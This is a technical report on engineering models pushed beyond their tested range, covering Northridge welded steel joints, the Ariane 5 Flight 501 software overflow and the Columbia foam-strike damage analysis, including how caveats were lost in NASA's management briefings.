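The two joints with the usual wire broke without any plastic rotation, although their beams were no deeper than some that had performed well twenty years earlier, so size cannot be the whole explanation. Tougher weld metal prevented fractures in the welds, but the beam flanges then usually cracked next to the weld access hole. The strength of the steel probably mattered too. Popov's group tested three otherwise identical joints for SAC. The two whose steel yielded at about 60,000 psi averaged 0.006 radians of plastic rotation, and the one whose steel yielded at about 40,000 psi reached 0.011, but three joints are weak evidence.

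### Why a larger joint can be more brittle

When a beam bends, one flange stretches and the other shortens. Suppose the steel next to the joint can stretch or shorten by 2 per cent over a length of 12 inches before something tears. Each flange then changes length by 0.24 inches, and the beam end turns through an angle of

rotation = 2 × 0.24 ÷ depth of beam

The rotation comes to 0.06 radians for a beam 8 inches deep, 0.02 for one of 24 inches and 0.013 for one of 36. These figures are invented, but the relation is general. The steel can stretch no further in a deep beam than in a shallow one, and the length over which it yields depends mainly on the beam's span. Doubling the depth therefore halves the rotation, as Roeder explains. Scaling up the whole joint, span included, would not reduce the rotation, but designers made beams deeper without lengthening them in proportion.

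A second effect comes from thickness, which can make the steel brittle. A strip of steel under tension normally thins as it yields. In the middle of a thick flange welded to a heavy column, the surrounding metal keeps the steel from thinning. The steel then yields less easily, the stress rises further, and a small flaw in the weld can start a crack that runs through the flange. Deep beams usually have thicker flanges, so both effects grew as designers used fewer and larger joints.

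### Ariane 5's guidance unit

Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996 and broke up about half a minute after takeoff. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, the report of the inquiry board chaired by Lions (1996), traces the loss to the inertial reference system, the unit that measures a rocket's motion and orientation. Ariane 5 carried two of these units, one active and one on standby, with identical software and practically the same design as on Ariane 4.

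The failure began in an alignment function that Ariane 5 did not need after lift-off. Before launch, the unit aligns itself by working out which way is down and which way is north while the rocket stands still. On Ariane 4 this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could restart the countdown after a last-second halt without waiting 45 minutes for a new alignment. This feature had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown, but its engineers kept the feature, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

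The function calculates horizontal bias, which is related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. The program converted this value from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. About 30 seconds into the flight, the value exceeded that limit and the conversion failed. The engineers had specified that a unit should shut down after any such error, because they expected errors to come from random hardware faults, which a standby unit can cover. But the standby unit was running the same software and failed first, about a twentieth of a second before the active unit. The main computer then processed the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned sharply, and aerodynamic forces broke it apart.

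### A margin that held only for Ariane 4

The programmers had considered this kind of error. They found seven variables whose conversion could fail but protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent of its capacity. They left horizontal bias and two others unprotected because they judged that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

That reasoning about horizontal bias was in effect a model, which predicted that this physical quantity would stay below a certain value for the first 40 seconds of flight. The prediction fit Ariane 4's flight path, and no Ariane 4 flight contradicted it, but Ariane 5's horizontal velocity built up five times faster.

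By a rough calculation, Ariane 4 had a safety factor of nearly four. If the bias grew steadily in proportion to horizontal velocity, Ariane 4 would have been at a fifth of the limit at about 30 seconds, when Ariane 5 reached it, and at about 27 per cent after 40 seconds. That margin would be generous in most engineering, but it was too small for a fivefold increase in horizontal velocity.

A test with Ariane 5's trajectory would have revealed the problem, and the project missed two chances to run one. The first was when the supplier tested the unit. Contractors at several levels had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so the supplier had no reason to test against it. The supplier tested the unit thoroughly for environmental conditions, some harsher than Ariane 5 was expected to produce.

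Simulations of the whole flight were the second chance to catch the error. The team originally planned to include the real guidance units, but in 1992 it decided to simulate them in software. Lions gives several reasons, including that the units were already fully qualified on their own and that the test equipment could not generate precise enough signals. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but thought it risky to assume that earlier qualification, or use on Ariane 4, had validated the units for Ariane 5. After the accident, engineers ran the software with the trajectory of the lost flight, and it failed in the same way.

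### Was it just a software fault?

One can argue that no model failed on Ariane 5 and that a bug destroyed the rocket. The board blamed "specification and design errors in the software", and Lions writes that the decision to shut down the processor finally proved fatal. If the units had kept sending their best estimates, a failed conversion in an unnecessary function might have done no harm. Many bugs appear only with unusual inputs, and calling each one a model used outside its domain would make the idea useless.

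Ariane 5's inertial reference unit shut down as its specification required, so checking the unit against the specification would not have exposed the fault. Nobody could tell from the code alone whether the number conversion would fail, because that depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The programmers left the conversion unprotected because they believed the value would stay within range, and successful Ariane 4 flights seemed to support that belief. The case therefore belongs in this report, though it is less clear than the Northridge steel joint. The "model" was only an upper limit on one quantity, and there is no evidence that anyone compared it with Ariane 5's trajectory.

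### Inherited evidence

The steel joint left its domain of validity over about twenty years, as designers made the beams deeper and mills made the steel stronger. It kept the same name and general shape, and no single change was an obvious moment to repeat the tests. The guidance unit barely changed, but engineers moved it to a new rocket in one step that everyone on the project knew about. Comparing the two rockets' trajectories would have taken very little effort, whereas finding out how a 36-inch beam behaves takes full-size tests.

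Engineers had warning of the steel joint's weakness because its welds kept breaking in laboratories. There was no such warning on Ariane 4, because a number that stays below its limit has no visible effect, whatever the margin.

In both cases engineers relied on a label, "prequalified" for the joint and "qualified" for the guidance unit, without a list of the conditions it was based on. Lions thought that a statement of operating limits should be required for all mission-critical equipment, and that such a statement would have exposed the mismatch with Ariane 5's trajectory.

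In September 1994 the Uniform Building Code's publishers withdrew the joint's prequalified status and required designers to support their joints with tests. Many of the first new tests used very heavy 36-inch beams, so designers who relied on them had to use those sizes. Requiring tests guarded against extrapolation better than against chance, because officials came to ask for two or three matching tests, and a joint that fails one time in ten will pass three in a row 73 per cent of the time.

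## The Columbia debris analysis, 2003

In January 2003, engineers assessed the damage from a piece of foam that had struck the space shuttle Columbia. The piece was the size of a small suitcase, while the largest in their tests was a little bigger than a golf ball. After the Northridge earthquake, officials could restrict designers to the sizes of steel beam that had passed tests, but the Columbia engineers had no control over the size of the foam.

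### The strike

Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003. Foam insulation kept ice from forming on the shuttle's external fuel tank, which held liquid oxygen and hydrogen. About 82 seconds into the flight, a block of foam broke away near a strut that joined the tank to the shuttle and hit the left wing at roughly 500 miles an hour. Engineers found the impact on film the next day, spent the following week estimating the damage, and concluded that the shuttle could return safely. On 1 February it broke up during re-entry, 16 minutes before its scheduled landing, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that the foam had made a hole in the front edge of the wing. Hot gas entered through the hole during re-entry and melted the aluminium structure inside until the wing failed.

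Two different materials protected the wing from heat. Most of the underside had tiles of very light silica fibre, usually about two inches thick, with a thin glass coating that a thumbnail could mark. The leading edge, which could reach 1,650°C, had panels of reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC), a hard, brittle composite less than a quarter of an inch thick. The engineers used one formula for damage to the tiles and another for damage to the RCC. The RCC was the material that broke, although most accounts concentrate on the tile formula, called Crater.

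The shuttle's designers had not expected either material to face a large impact. Their specification required the heat protection to withstand a blow of 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a one-ounce weight dropped an inch. It also prohibited the tank from shedding dangerous debris. The board's best estimate was that a 1.67-pound block of foam hit Columbia at about 775 feet per second, which gives an impact energy of more than 15,000 foot-pounds.

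### The Crater equation

Crater predicts how deep a piece of debris digs into a tile:

p = K × d × (L/d)^0.45 × (V − V\*)^(2/3)

K combines a fitted constant with the properties of the debris and the tile:

K = 0.0195 × ρP^0.27 ÷ (ρT^(1/6) × ST^(1/4))

The values below come from *Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact* (Parker, Chao and colleagues, 2003) and are for one of the cases Boeing's engineers analyzed during the flight.

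| Symbol | Meaning | Value for Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| p | Depth of penetration | 3.4 inches (the result) |
| L | Length of the debris | 20 inches |
| d | Diameter or width of the debris | 6 inches |
| ρP | Density of the debris | 0.0014 pounds per cubic inch |
| V | Speed at right angles to the tile | 1,500 inches per second |
| V\* | Speed needed to break the tile's coating | 400 inches per second |
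| ST | Compressive strength of the tile | 53 pounds per square inch (psi) |
| ρT | Density of the tile | 0.0052 pounds per cubic inch |
| 0.0195 | Constant fitted to test data | |

V is much lower than the foam's speed because the foam struck at a shallow angle. At 720 feet per second and 10 degrees, only 125 feet per second (1,500 inches per second) is directed into the tile. With these rounded values, the formula gives 3.2 inches, close to the engineers' figure.

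The equation dates from 1966, when Apollo engineers fitted a formula to data on tiny, extremely fast particles striking metal. They wanted to know how deeply micrometeoroids would pit a spacecraft. Between 1979 and 1985, engineers adapted the formula to shuttle tiles, which are far softer than metal, and to much slower debris. They could do this because the exponents came from curve fitting, so new data could supply new constants. As with the erosion formula for Challenger's O-rings, the fit does not explain why depth should vary with size as the formula predicts.

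The tests behind Crater included ice drops in 1978 and foam shots in 1979. In 1999 Southwest Research Institute fired about 200 more pieces of foam at tiles. None of the test pieces exceeded three cubic inches, and they hit single tiles instead of the close-fitting rows on a real wing. According to the board, nobody tested larger debris because nobody believed that it could hit the shuttle. That belief was hard to defend by 1999, because flights had lost a 19-by-12-inch piece of foam from the same part of the tank in 1983 and a 26-by-10-inch piece in 1992. The 1992 flight returned with the largest area of tile damage in the programme's history.

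### What lay outside the tested range

Engineers normally used Crater on launch day to check whether small pieces of ice on the tank were a threat. They had never used it for a shuttle already in orbit. The table compares the conditions that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board lists for the formula with those of the Columbia analysis.

| Quantity | Tested or approved range | Columbia analysis | Inside the range? |
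|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 (board) or 1,920 (engineers) | No, 400 or 640 times too large |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches | No, 3 times too large |
| Length ÷ diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 | Yes |
| Foam density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 | Yes |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 | Yes |
| Target | Single tiles of the lighter type | Rows of tiles, some of a denser type | No |

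The two volumes come from different estimates of the block's width. The engineers assumed a block of 20 by 16 by 6 inches in the tile analysis and 20 by 10 by 6 inches in the RCC analysis. Investigators later chose a block of about 1,200 cubic inches as the best match.

Crater's equation does not include volume, the quantity that was furthest outside the tests. An engineer checking the inputs one at a time would have found speed, density and shape within limits and only the diameter too large, by a factor of three, which sounds much less serious than the factor of 400 for volume. The approved diameter range also seems to have been wider than the range tested, because even a short cylinder two inches across has a volume of about six cubic inches.

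The effect of size on the prediction is easy to work out. Combining the two terms that contain d shows that depth grows as L^0.45 × d^0.55. The thinnest cylinders in the foam tests were 3/8 of an inch across, in lengths of up to three inches. Going from one of those three-inch cylinders to a cylinder of 6 by 20 inches multiplies the depth by

(20 ÷ 3)^0.45 × (6 ÷ 0.375)^0.55 = 2.3 × 4.6 ≈ 11

if all the other terms stay the same. A test crater a fifth of an inch deep would become one of more than two inches, enough to go through a typical tile.

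V\*, the speed needed to break the tile's coating, was lower for larger pieces of foam. In the tests it was 542 feet per second for the smallest pieces and 208 for those of three cubic inches. Parker and colleagues extended this trend to 1,920 cubic inches and got 33 feet per second. Columbia's foam was moving into the tile at about 125 feet per second, which is below every threshold in the tests. Even with the lowest, 208, Crater would have predicted no damage. The whole predicted crater therefore depended on extrapolating V\* over a 640-fold increase in volume. The trend may have been levelling off, because successive threefold increases in volume had lowered the threshold by 31, 29 and 22 per cent.

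The engineers had one full-size observation, the tile damaged in 1992, which had a gouge half an inch deep. The formula gave 0.53 inches for an impact angle of 3.2 degrees, but that angle was assumed and nobody had measured it. Changing it by two degrees triples the predicted depth to 1.6 inches, so the engineers could have matched almost any gouge by adjusting the angle.

### A prediction that the engineers discounted

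Crater's output was alarming, although in a common short version of the story NASA stretched the formula too far, got a reassuring answer and believed it. Two days after the accident, *Foam impact analysis expected no major damage* (Harwood, 2003) reported that NASA's analysts had expected no significant damage even if several tiles were missing. One passage in the board's report says that NASA used Crater to determine that the strike was not a threat. Both descriptions fit NASA's analysis as a whole, but not Crater's own output.

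Parker and colleagues applied Crater to nine combinations of tile type and location. The predicted crater was deeper than the tile in six cases, about as deep in two, and shallower in one. At one location, the predicted depth was 3.4 inches for a tile no more than two inches thick. Taken literally, these results meant that the foam could have stripped the tiles and left the wing's aluminium skin exposed during re-entry.

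The engineers thought the real damage would be shallower than Crater predicted, partly because the formula had overpredicted the depth of damage in the small tests and sometimes predicted damage where there was none. Crater also ignored the dense bottom layer of each tile, which is much stronger than the rest. The engineers assumed that this layer, about 0.2 inches thick, would survive. Their heat calculations started from that assumption and predicted that losing one tile would damage the structure locally without burning through it.

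Later work shows how strong the argument from small tests was. After the accident, Stellingwerf, Robinson and colleagues, in *Foam-on-Tile Impact Modeling for the STS-107 Investigation*, compared what they believed was the Crater formula with ten of the shots fired in 1999. For seven of them, it predicted 1.4 to 2.1 times the measured depth. If it had overpredicted by the same factors for foam as large as the piece that hit Columbia, dividing by 2.1 would have made every predicted crater shallower than its tile, but dividing by 1.4 would have left three too deep. The formula also erred in the unsafe direction for one shot at 10 degrees, where it predicted no damage but the foam left a crater a tenth of an inch deep, although that foam was moving more than twice as fast as Columbia's.

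The evidence that Crater was conservative came entirely from pieces of three cubic inches or less, so, as with the steel bar, it did not extend to larger ones. At 640 times the tested volume, Crater predicted exposed metal, and if the engineers did not trust it there, they had no prediction. They rejected its result but still assumed that it overestimated damage at that size. Their argument about the dense layer was better because it relied on how tiles are built, though nobody had tested it by firing a large block of foam at a tile.

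The engineer who ran Crater had formal training in it but had used it only twice, and he had reservations about applying it to such a large piece of foam. He did not consult the more experienced Boeing staff in California, who had handed over responsibility for the program that month. More general impact programs existed, but NASA and Boeing had not approved them because matching them to test data would have taken time.

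### The leading edge

For the RCC, the engineers used a formula similar to Crater that Rockwell, the shuttle's builder, had calibrated in 1984 to help designers decide how thick a panel had to be to withstand ice. The calibration tests used ice cylinders 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long, because engineers at the time considered ice the only realistic threat to the panels. Nobody had test data for foam hitting RCC.

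Columbia's foam had about 500 times the volume of one of those ice cylinders. Parker and colleagues report depths for a block of 1,200 cubic inches at 720 feet per second. A panel was nominally 0.233 inches thick.

| Impact angle | Predicted depth (inches) | Share of panel thickness |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.11 | 47% |
| 10° | 0.18 | 77% |
| 15° | 0.23 | 99% |
| 20° | 0.28 | 120% |
| 25° | 0.33 | 142% |

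The formula therefore predicted that foam would go through the panel at impact angles above about 15 degrees. A separate analysis of the debris's path produced a set of possible impact points. Most were on the tiles, but one was on the leading edge at 21 degrees, where the formula gives a penetration depth about a quarter greater than the panel's thickness.

The engineers cleared this case by judgement. They reasoned that foam is lighter and softer than ice, so a panel that could survive ice at 15 degrees could survive foam at 21. Some of the team were uncomfortable with this, but nobody analysed the RCC further. The team concentrated on the tiles, probably in part because people at NASA had long believed that foam could not damage the panels. The managers who decided that the shuttle was safe never received a full account of these assumptions.

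Foam probably does less harm than ice when the pieces have the same size and speed. But the engineers' inputs already included the foam's density, so the calculation may have accounted for its lightness before they allowed for it again. Softness was the other reason to expect less damage, but they had no measurements of how much protection it gave, and the 1984 tests had not included any foam. The panels' good flight record was weak evidence, because no one knows of an earlier large block that hit one.

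### Shooting foam at a wing

Investigators fired foam at shuttle parts at Southwest Research Institute in the spring and summer of 2003, using a nitrogen-powered gun with a 35-foot barrel. The board wanted to know what damage the foam could do, and some people at NASA still doubted that it could break reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC).

Before relying on these tests, the investigators checked whether they represented flight conditions. The foam had hit Columbia at about 66,000 feet, where air pressure is around a fifteenth of that on the ground. Researchers at NASA's Glenn Research Center in Ohio fired small foam cylinders at load sensors at both pressures. Melis, Pereira and colleagues report in *Columbia Accident Investigation and Return-to-Flight Effort* that the foam broke up differently in thin air but delivered almost the same force. The similar force justified full-scale tests in the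 open air at ground level.

The first target was a landing-gear door covered with tiles, because engineers had worried during the flight about the seals around that door. Five shots at 717 to 827 feet per second and angles of 5 to 13 degrees caused only small gouges, which started at the edges of tiles. The Washington Times (2003) reported that the board then ruled out the door as the site of the hole.

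The investigators had very few spare RCC panels, so they practised on fibreglass ones from Enterprise, a shuttle that never flew in space. They then fired at two RCC panels that had flown many missions:

| | Panel 6, from Discovery | Panel 8, from Atlantis |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier flights | 30 | 26 |
| Foam | 1.67 pounds | 1.67 pounds |
| Speed (feet per second) | 768 | 777 |
| Damage | Crack 5.5 inches long, and a cracked seal next to the panel | Hole about 16 by 17 inches, and cracks up to 11 inches long |

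The crack in panel 6 would probably not have let in enough hot gas to destroy the shuttle. Even so, Warwick reported in Flight International that Scott Hubbard, a board member, said nobody would fly with a crack of even three inches. The shot at panel 8, on 7 July, surprised the people running the test, according to another report by Warwick. Hubbard said the test had established the direct cause of the accident.

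The test proves that foam of this kind can break a leading edge, but not that Columbia's panel broke in the same way, because the outcome depends heavily on where and how the foam hits. The investigators chose the aiming point to produce high loads, and they added three degrees to the impact angle to compensate for the real block's spin, which the test block lacked. Two nearly identical shots at neighbouring parts of the wing had produced a crack in one case and a huge hole in the other. The case for panel 8 as the site of the damage therefore also depends on the wreckage and on temperature and other sensor readings from the wing, which had pointed to that panel before the test.

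### Why size mattered for one material and not the other

The board also commissioned its own calculations, which James Walker of Southwest Research Institute reported in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Impact Modeling* (2003). He crushed samples of foam and tile in a press to measure their strength. The foam started to crush at 32 psi and the tile at 50, so foam can only damage a tile if the impact pushes the pressure at the surface up to 50 psi. Walker calculated the speed at right angles to the tile that is needed to do that, in metres per second:

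12.5 + 5.0 + 50.8 ≈ 68

The first term is the speed at which the foam starts to crush. The next allows for the tile giving way slightly. The last and largest is the extra speed needed to squeeze the crushed foam until it presses hard enough to crush the tile. The total speed needed to break the tile is 224 feet per second. It doesn't depend on the size of the foam, though a bigger block digs a bigger crater if it breaks the tile.

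This agrees well with the 1999 tests, except for the thinnest pieces of foam, which needed more speed. Walker thinks these probably buckled before they could press fully on the tile. If so, part of the trend the engineers had extrapolated to 33 feet per second came from the slenderness of the test pieces, and the true threshold was nearly seven times higher.

At 720 feet per second, foam reaches Walker's threshold at an angle of about 18 degrees. Stellingwerf and colleagues, using a different program, found that foam at about 500 miles an hour causes appreciable tile damage above about 20 degrees. The board put the angle for a strike on the tiles at around five degrees, and the landing-gear door tests confirmed that such strikes do little harm. The engineers were therefore probably right that Crater greatly overstated the tile damage, although their evidence was poor.

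The margin was smaller than this suggests. Walker calculated that tiles 20 per cent weaker would crush at only 129 feet per second, about the speed in the engineers' 10-degree case. Spin also mattered, because the ends of a 19-inch block turning 30 times a second move at 150 feet per second, which can push an otherwise harmless strike past the threshold. Investigators later lowered their estimate of the spin to 18 turns a second. By the same calculation, a strike at 775 feet per second and 8 degrees would then stay just below the threshold. The tile damaged in 1992 is another reason for caution, because the angle assumed for that strike was far too shallow to reach the threshold. Tile edges, spin or a steeper angle may explain the damage.

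RCC behaves differently because it does not crush under the foam. The whole panel bends, and it breaks if the total force is large enough. Force is pressure times area, so the size of the block matters a great deal. Walker estimated that the foam pressed on panel 8 with an average of about 48 psi, somewhat more than the pressure in a car tyre, but over 193 square inches, for a total force of about 9,150 pounds. On panel 6 the area was 110 square inches and the force about 5,850 pounds, which fits the lesser damage there. By comparison, the ice cylinders of 1984 had a face of 0.6 square inches.

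The RCC formula predicts how deep a projectile digs into a panel and doesn't account for bending, which is how panel 8 failed. Its 15-degree limit still turned out to be reasonable, since Walker puts the average angle of impact on that panel at 17.5 degrees. The agreement is probably luck, because the formula doesn't model the way the panel failed.

Melis and colleagues fired foam cylinders 1.25 inches across and three inches long at strips of RCC 1.5 inches wide. A strip survived a shot at 397 feet per second, two cracked at 555 and 600, and one broke in two at 695. Walker calculated that the large block's speed at right angles to the surface of panel 8 was only about 260 feet per second when it hit. If the small shots were head-on, as seems likely, foam the size of Crater's test pieces would not have harmed RCC at that speed. A modest test programme before the accident could therefore have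 been falsely reassuring unless it had also used larger pieces of foam.

Walker's calculations for RCC deserve less confidence than those for tiles. His program calculated the stress in a panel but had no rule for when the panel would break, so he inferred a breaking stress of roughly 28,000 to 30,000 psi from the same two shots he was modelling, which is calibration as defined at the start of this report. Melis and colleagues report that a more detailed finite element model matched the panel 8 test well, though it is unclear from their account how much of the match was a prediction.

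### Crater after the accident

NASA kept relying heavily on Crater during the investigation. One of its working groups required the test programme to validate the formula, which was one of the reasons the board took control of the test plans. The board found Crater inadequate for judging debris damage before, during or after a flight. It recommended that NASA develop, validate and maintain computer models based on the physics of impacts.

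Stellingwerf and colleagues simulated foam striking tile and also refitted the old formula to the 1999 data. Once they excluded one odd shot, their simulation came within about 11 per cent of the measured depth on average, against 57 per cent for the old formula. The refit changed the formula's constant and one exponent. For debris shaped like Columbia's, and the same speed above the threshold, the refitted formula gives a little over half the old depth. They recommend it for quick estimates, at least within the range of the tests. NASA also developed a fast replacement, the *Foam-on-Tile Damage Model*, which takes into account the type and mass of the foam, its speed and angle, the type of tile and, unlike Crater, whether the tile has flown before.

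Before the next shuttle flight, Spaceflight Now reported further tests showing that foam pieces as light as 0.044 pounds could, at some impact speeds and angles, damage the leading edge enough to threaten re-entry. Such a piece has a volume of about 30 cubic inches, ten times that of the largest piece in Crater's tests and a fortieth that of the block that hit Columbia.

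## How the caveats were lost between Columbia's engineers and managers

Several engineers said, both in writing and aloud, that the foam that hit Columbia was far larger than any piece in the tests used to develop the Crater model. But no one mentioned the size difference when the managers in charge of the flight discussed the strike on the morning of 24 January 2003, eight days before the shuttle was due to land.

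Three groups handled the question. Engineers from NASA, Boeing and United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most shuttle operations, formed a Debris Assessment Team to do the analysis. They reported to the Mission Evaluation Room, which gave engineering support to flights and whose chief manager was Don McCormack. He reported to the Mission Management Team, whose chair, Linda Ham, had the final say on most matters during the flight. NASA's rules required her team to meet every day, but it met five times in 16 days.

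Under NASA's procedures, the debris team should have become a "tiger team", with set duties and a manager responsible for it. Nobody gave it that status, and the only guidance it received was when managers wanted the results.

### From the analyst to the minutes

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board used e-mails, logs and recordings of meetings to reconstruct what each group said. The table traces the warning that the strike was far outside Crater's test data.

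| Stage | What people said or wrote | What had dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing analyst, 18 to 19 January | Crater predicts damage deeper than the tile. He has reservations about using it for so large a piece | Nothing yet |
| Slide for the briefing | The title announces "conservatism". The last two lines put the flight far outside the tests, at 1,920 cubic inches against 3 | Any statement of what this means for the prediction |
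| Team's briefing to McCormack, 24 January, 7:00 a.m. | The point of impact is very uncertain, and Crater's test pieces were 640 times smaller. The analysis shows no threat to the shuttle | The team's wish for pictures of the wing |
| McCormack to Ham's team, 8:00 a.m., without charts | The size, location and angle are uncertain, and one case is unfinished. The analysis does not indicate a burn-through | The fact that Crater was outside its range |
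| Ham's restatement | No burn-through, so no catastrophic damage, only tiles to replace | All the uncertainty |
| Official minutes of the 8:00 meeting | No mention of the strike | Everything |

McCormack told the meeting that there was a lot of uncertainty, but he was describing uncertainty about the inputs: how big the foam was, where it hit and at what angle. Engineers can deal with that by running the model for a range of inputs, and the team had run five cases, so a listener could reasonably conclude that the answer was safe across the whole range. The warning about the model itself was lost. Even if the engineers had known the size, place and angle exactly, they would have had no tested way to calculate the depth of damage. McCormack introduced Crater as the engineers' "official evaluation tool", which gave it authority in a case where it deserved little.

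The wording also became more definite as Ham repeated it. McCormack said the thermal analysis did not indicate a potential for burn-through. Ham asked whether that meant no catastrophic damage, and he agreed. She did press him once, when he said there could be significant tile damage, and he explained that the shuttle might lose an entire tile. She then asked whether this would only mean repairs after landing, and he said yes. Calvin Schomburg, a tile expert whom managers trusted, added that he saw no danger, though some people listening by telephone couldn't hear him.

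Two of the board's findings are not quite consistent with this record. The board found that nobody presented the assumptions in full to the Mission Evaluation Room, yet its narrative describes the team stressing at 7:00 that Crater's test pieces were hundreds of times smaller than the foam. Both can be true if the team gave the number without explaining that it left them with no reliable prediction. The board also found that the briefings did not address damage to the RCC, the brittle material of the wing's leading edge. In the transcript, however, McCormack says that the foam could have hit the RCC and that "we don't see any issue" if it did. Ham's team was therefore reassured about the part that broke, but was not told that the reassurance rested on judgement.

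One smaller caveat did reach senior managers. Rodney Rocha, a NASA structural engineer who co-chaired the debris team, thought Ham had left the meeting believing that all the cases were finished. He e-mailed McCormack on 26 January to say so, and McCormack told Ham's team the next day that the work had still been under way at the time of the meeting. By then the last case, a strike near the landing-gear door, had also been judged safe. A correction could therefore reach senior managers in a day if an engineer said exactly what was missing and who needed to know. Nobody did this for Crater's range, probably because the engineers thought they had already dealt with the problem by arguing that the formula exaggerated damage.

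Late on 23 January, before either briefing, flight director Steve Stich e-mailed Columbia's commander and pilot in case a reporter asked about the strike. He wrote that the strike was otherwise not even worth mentioning, that experts had no concern about damage to the tiles or RCC, and that there was "absolutely no concern for entry". At the 8:00 meeting, an official told Ham's team of this message about 25 minutes before McCormack described the analysis.

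### Three requests for pictures

The engineers could have bypassed Crater by getting pictures of the wing. Rocha said some of his older colleagues remembered outside agencies helping in this way in the early 1980s, when NASA was worried about missing tiles. The board counted three requests for pictures during Columbia's flight, and at least eight other occasions when someone might have discovered the damage.

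The engineers who reviewed the launch film were the first to request pictures of the wing in orbit, because none of their cameras had a clear view of the impact. On 17 January their chairman, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at the launch site, to look into getting them. On 21 January Bob White of United Space Alliance telephoned Lambert Austin, who was in charge of integrating the shuttle's systems, with a similar request from employees on the debris team. That afternoon, after the team's first formal meeting, Rocha e-mailed a request to his own engineering managers. Without pictures, he wrote, the answers might range "from acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible", with no way to narrow them down.

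Everyone on the team supported Rocha's request, but he did not send it through the flight's chain of command, partly because the managers in that chain had taken so little part in the team's work. Even after the accident, shuttle managers regarded the request as something the engineers would have liked rather than an operational need.

Austin telephoned the Defense Department on 21 January, and Hale called it on the morning of the 22nd. The military began to look for suitable cameras. Austin then told Ham about the requests. According to the board's reconstruction, she asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and they all said no, but she did not ask the debris team. NASA cancelled the request at 8:30 a.m., within 90 minutes of making it. A NASA liaison officer later e-mailed the military to thank them and to ask that future requests come through official channels.

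Ham worried that turning the shuttle to show its left wing would interrupt the science experiments. Managers also said earlier pictures had not been very sharp. But nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance needed to know what military cameras could do, and the board found no evidence that anyone tried to find out.

Pam Madera, the debris team's other chair, learned from a manager at United Space Alliance that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". When the board later asked team members what this meant, most of them shrugged, but they had taken it to mean showing that the foam had probably done dangerous damage, which they could not do without pictures. As on the eve of Challenger's launch, engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, when managers should have been asking for proof that it was safe.

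The "mandatory need" rule was also the wrong standard for deciding whether to look. If the engineers had put the chance of a hole in the wing at 5 per cent (an invented figure), that would have fallen far short of proving danger, but with seven people on board it would have been an excellent reason to interrupt some experiments for a photograph. The wide range of possible answers in Rocha's e-mail was a reason to get pictures, but under the rule it weakened his case.

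The team did not know that the refusal was partly a response to Hale's inquiry and not a considered answer to their own, and they concluded that they could not meet the standard. Rocha drafted an e-mail calling the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed a printed copy to a colleague but never sent the e-mail because he did not want to bypass the chain of command. When a member of the flight operations staff offered on 23 January to pursue pictures by another route, Rocha declined because he thought managers would still have to agree. That afternoon the team discussed adding a slide about the pictures to its briefing but decided against it. Several members later told the board that they had feared ridicule if they spoke up.

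Ham also said on 21 January that nobody could do much about damage during the flight, and Schomburg told Rocha much the same. Nobody had checked whether this was true. After the accident, the board asked NASA to study launching the shuttle Atlantis early to rescue the crew and repairing the wing in orbit. The board concluded that such an effort might have brought the astronauts home. In the study, NASA assumed that the first pictures would be inconclusive and that astronauts would find the hole on a spacewalk, so it doesn't show that pictures alone would have revealed the damage. But even inconclusive pictures could have prompted the spacewalk.

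### Tufte's reading of the slide

Edward Tufte, who had criticised the charts behind the Challenger launch, also blamed a presentation for part of what went wrong on Columbia. In *The Cognitive Style of PowerPoint* (Tufte, 2003), he analyses a Boeing slide titled *Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration* from the 7:00 briefing, and counts six levels of hierarchy for 11 short sentences. The reassuring title is the most prominent text. The fact that undermines it, that the foam ramp's volume was 1,920 cubic inches compared with 3 in the tests, is in the smallest type at the bottom.

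Tufte also objects to the slide's language. "Significant" and "significantly" appear five times, with meanings ranging from a detectable difference in a small test to enough damage to kill everyone on board. In one line, readers have to work out that "it" means damage to the tiles. He suggests that an honest title would have included the "irrelevance of two models".

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reprinted much of Tufte's analysis of the slide and agreed with it. The board could easily understand how a senior manager might read the slide without realising that it concerned a threat to life. It also complained that NASA officials had repeatedly given it slides in place of technical reports. That complaint came from the board's own experience, but its reading of the slide largely followed Tufte's and so is not independent confirmation. In later comments on his website, Tufte notes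 that the group that reviewed NASA's return to flight in 2005 also judged PowerPoint unsuitable for engineering reports.

Tufte is right that the slide put its most important number in the worst place. He is less convincing when he argues that "conservatism" in the title referred to the choice of models and not to the predicted damage. The first finding under the title is that Crater had significantly overpredicted penetration of the tile coating, which was also one of the engineers' reasons for thinking that the real damage would be shallower than predicted. The title summed up what the team believed, but the evidence came entirely from small pieces of foam. A better layout would have made this easier to notice without changing the team's conclusion.

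Critics have also argued that Tufte blames a tool for its users' faults. The design specialist Don Norman replied in his essay *In Defense of PowerPoint* (2004) that slides, a speaker's notes and a printed handout do different jobs, and that slides should not carry as much detail as a document. Norman's criticism applies to Boeing's slides at least as well as Tufte's does. Tufte complains that slides in general hold too little, but by his own count the typical text slide in the three Boeing reports had 97 words, compared with 40 in a large sample from the internet. The engineers had crammed a technical report onto slides, which then also circulated as e-mail attachments.

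The timing is a more serious problem for Tufte's account. He writes that the reports satisfied officials that Columbia was in no danger, and that they therefore made no further attempt to assess the threat. But NASA cancelled the request for pictures on 22 January. The report on the predicted damage is dated the 23rd, and the team presented it on the 24th, so the slide cannot have caused that decision. Ham's team also did not see the charts at its 8:00 meeting, because McCormack gave his summary without them.

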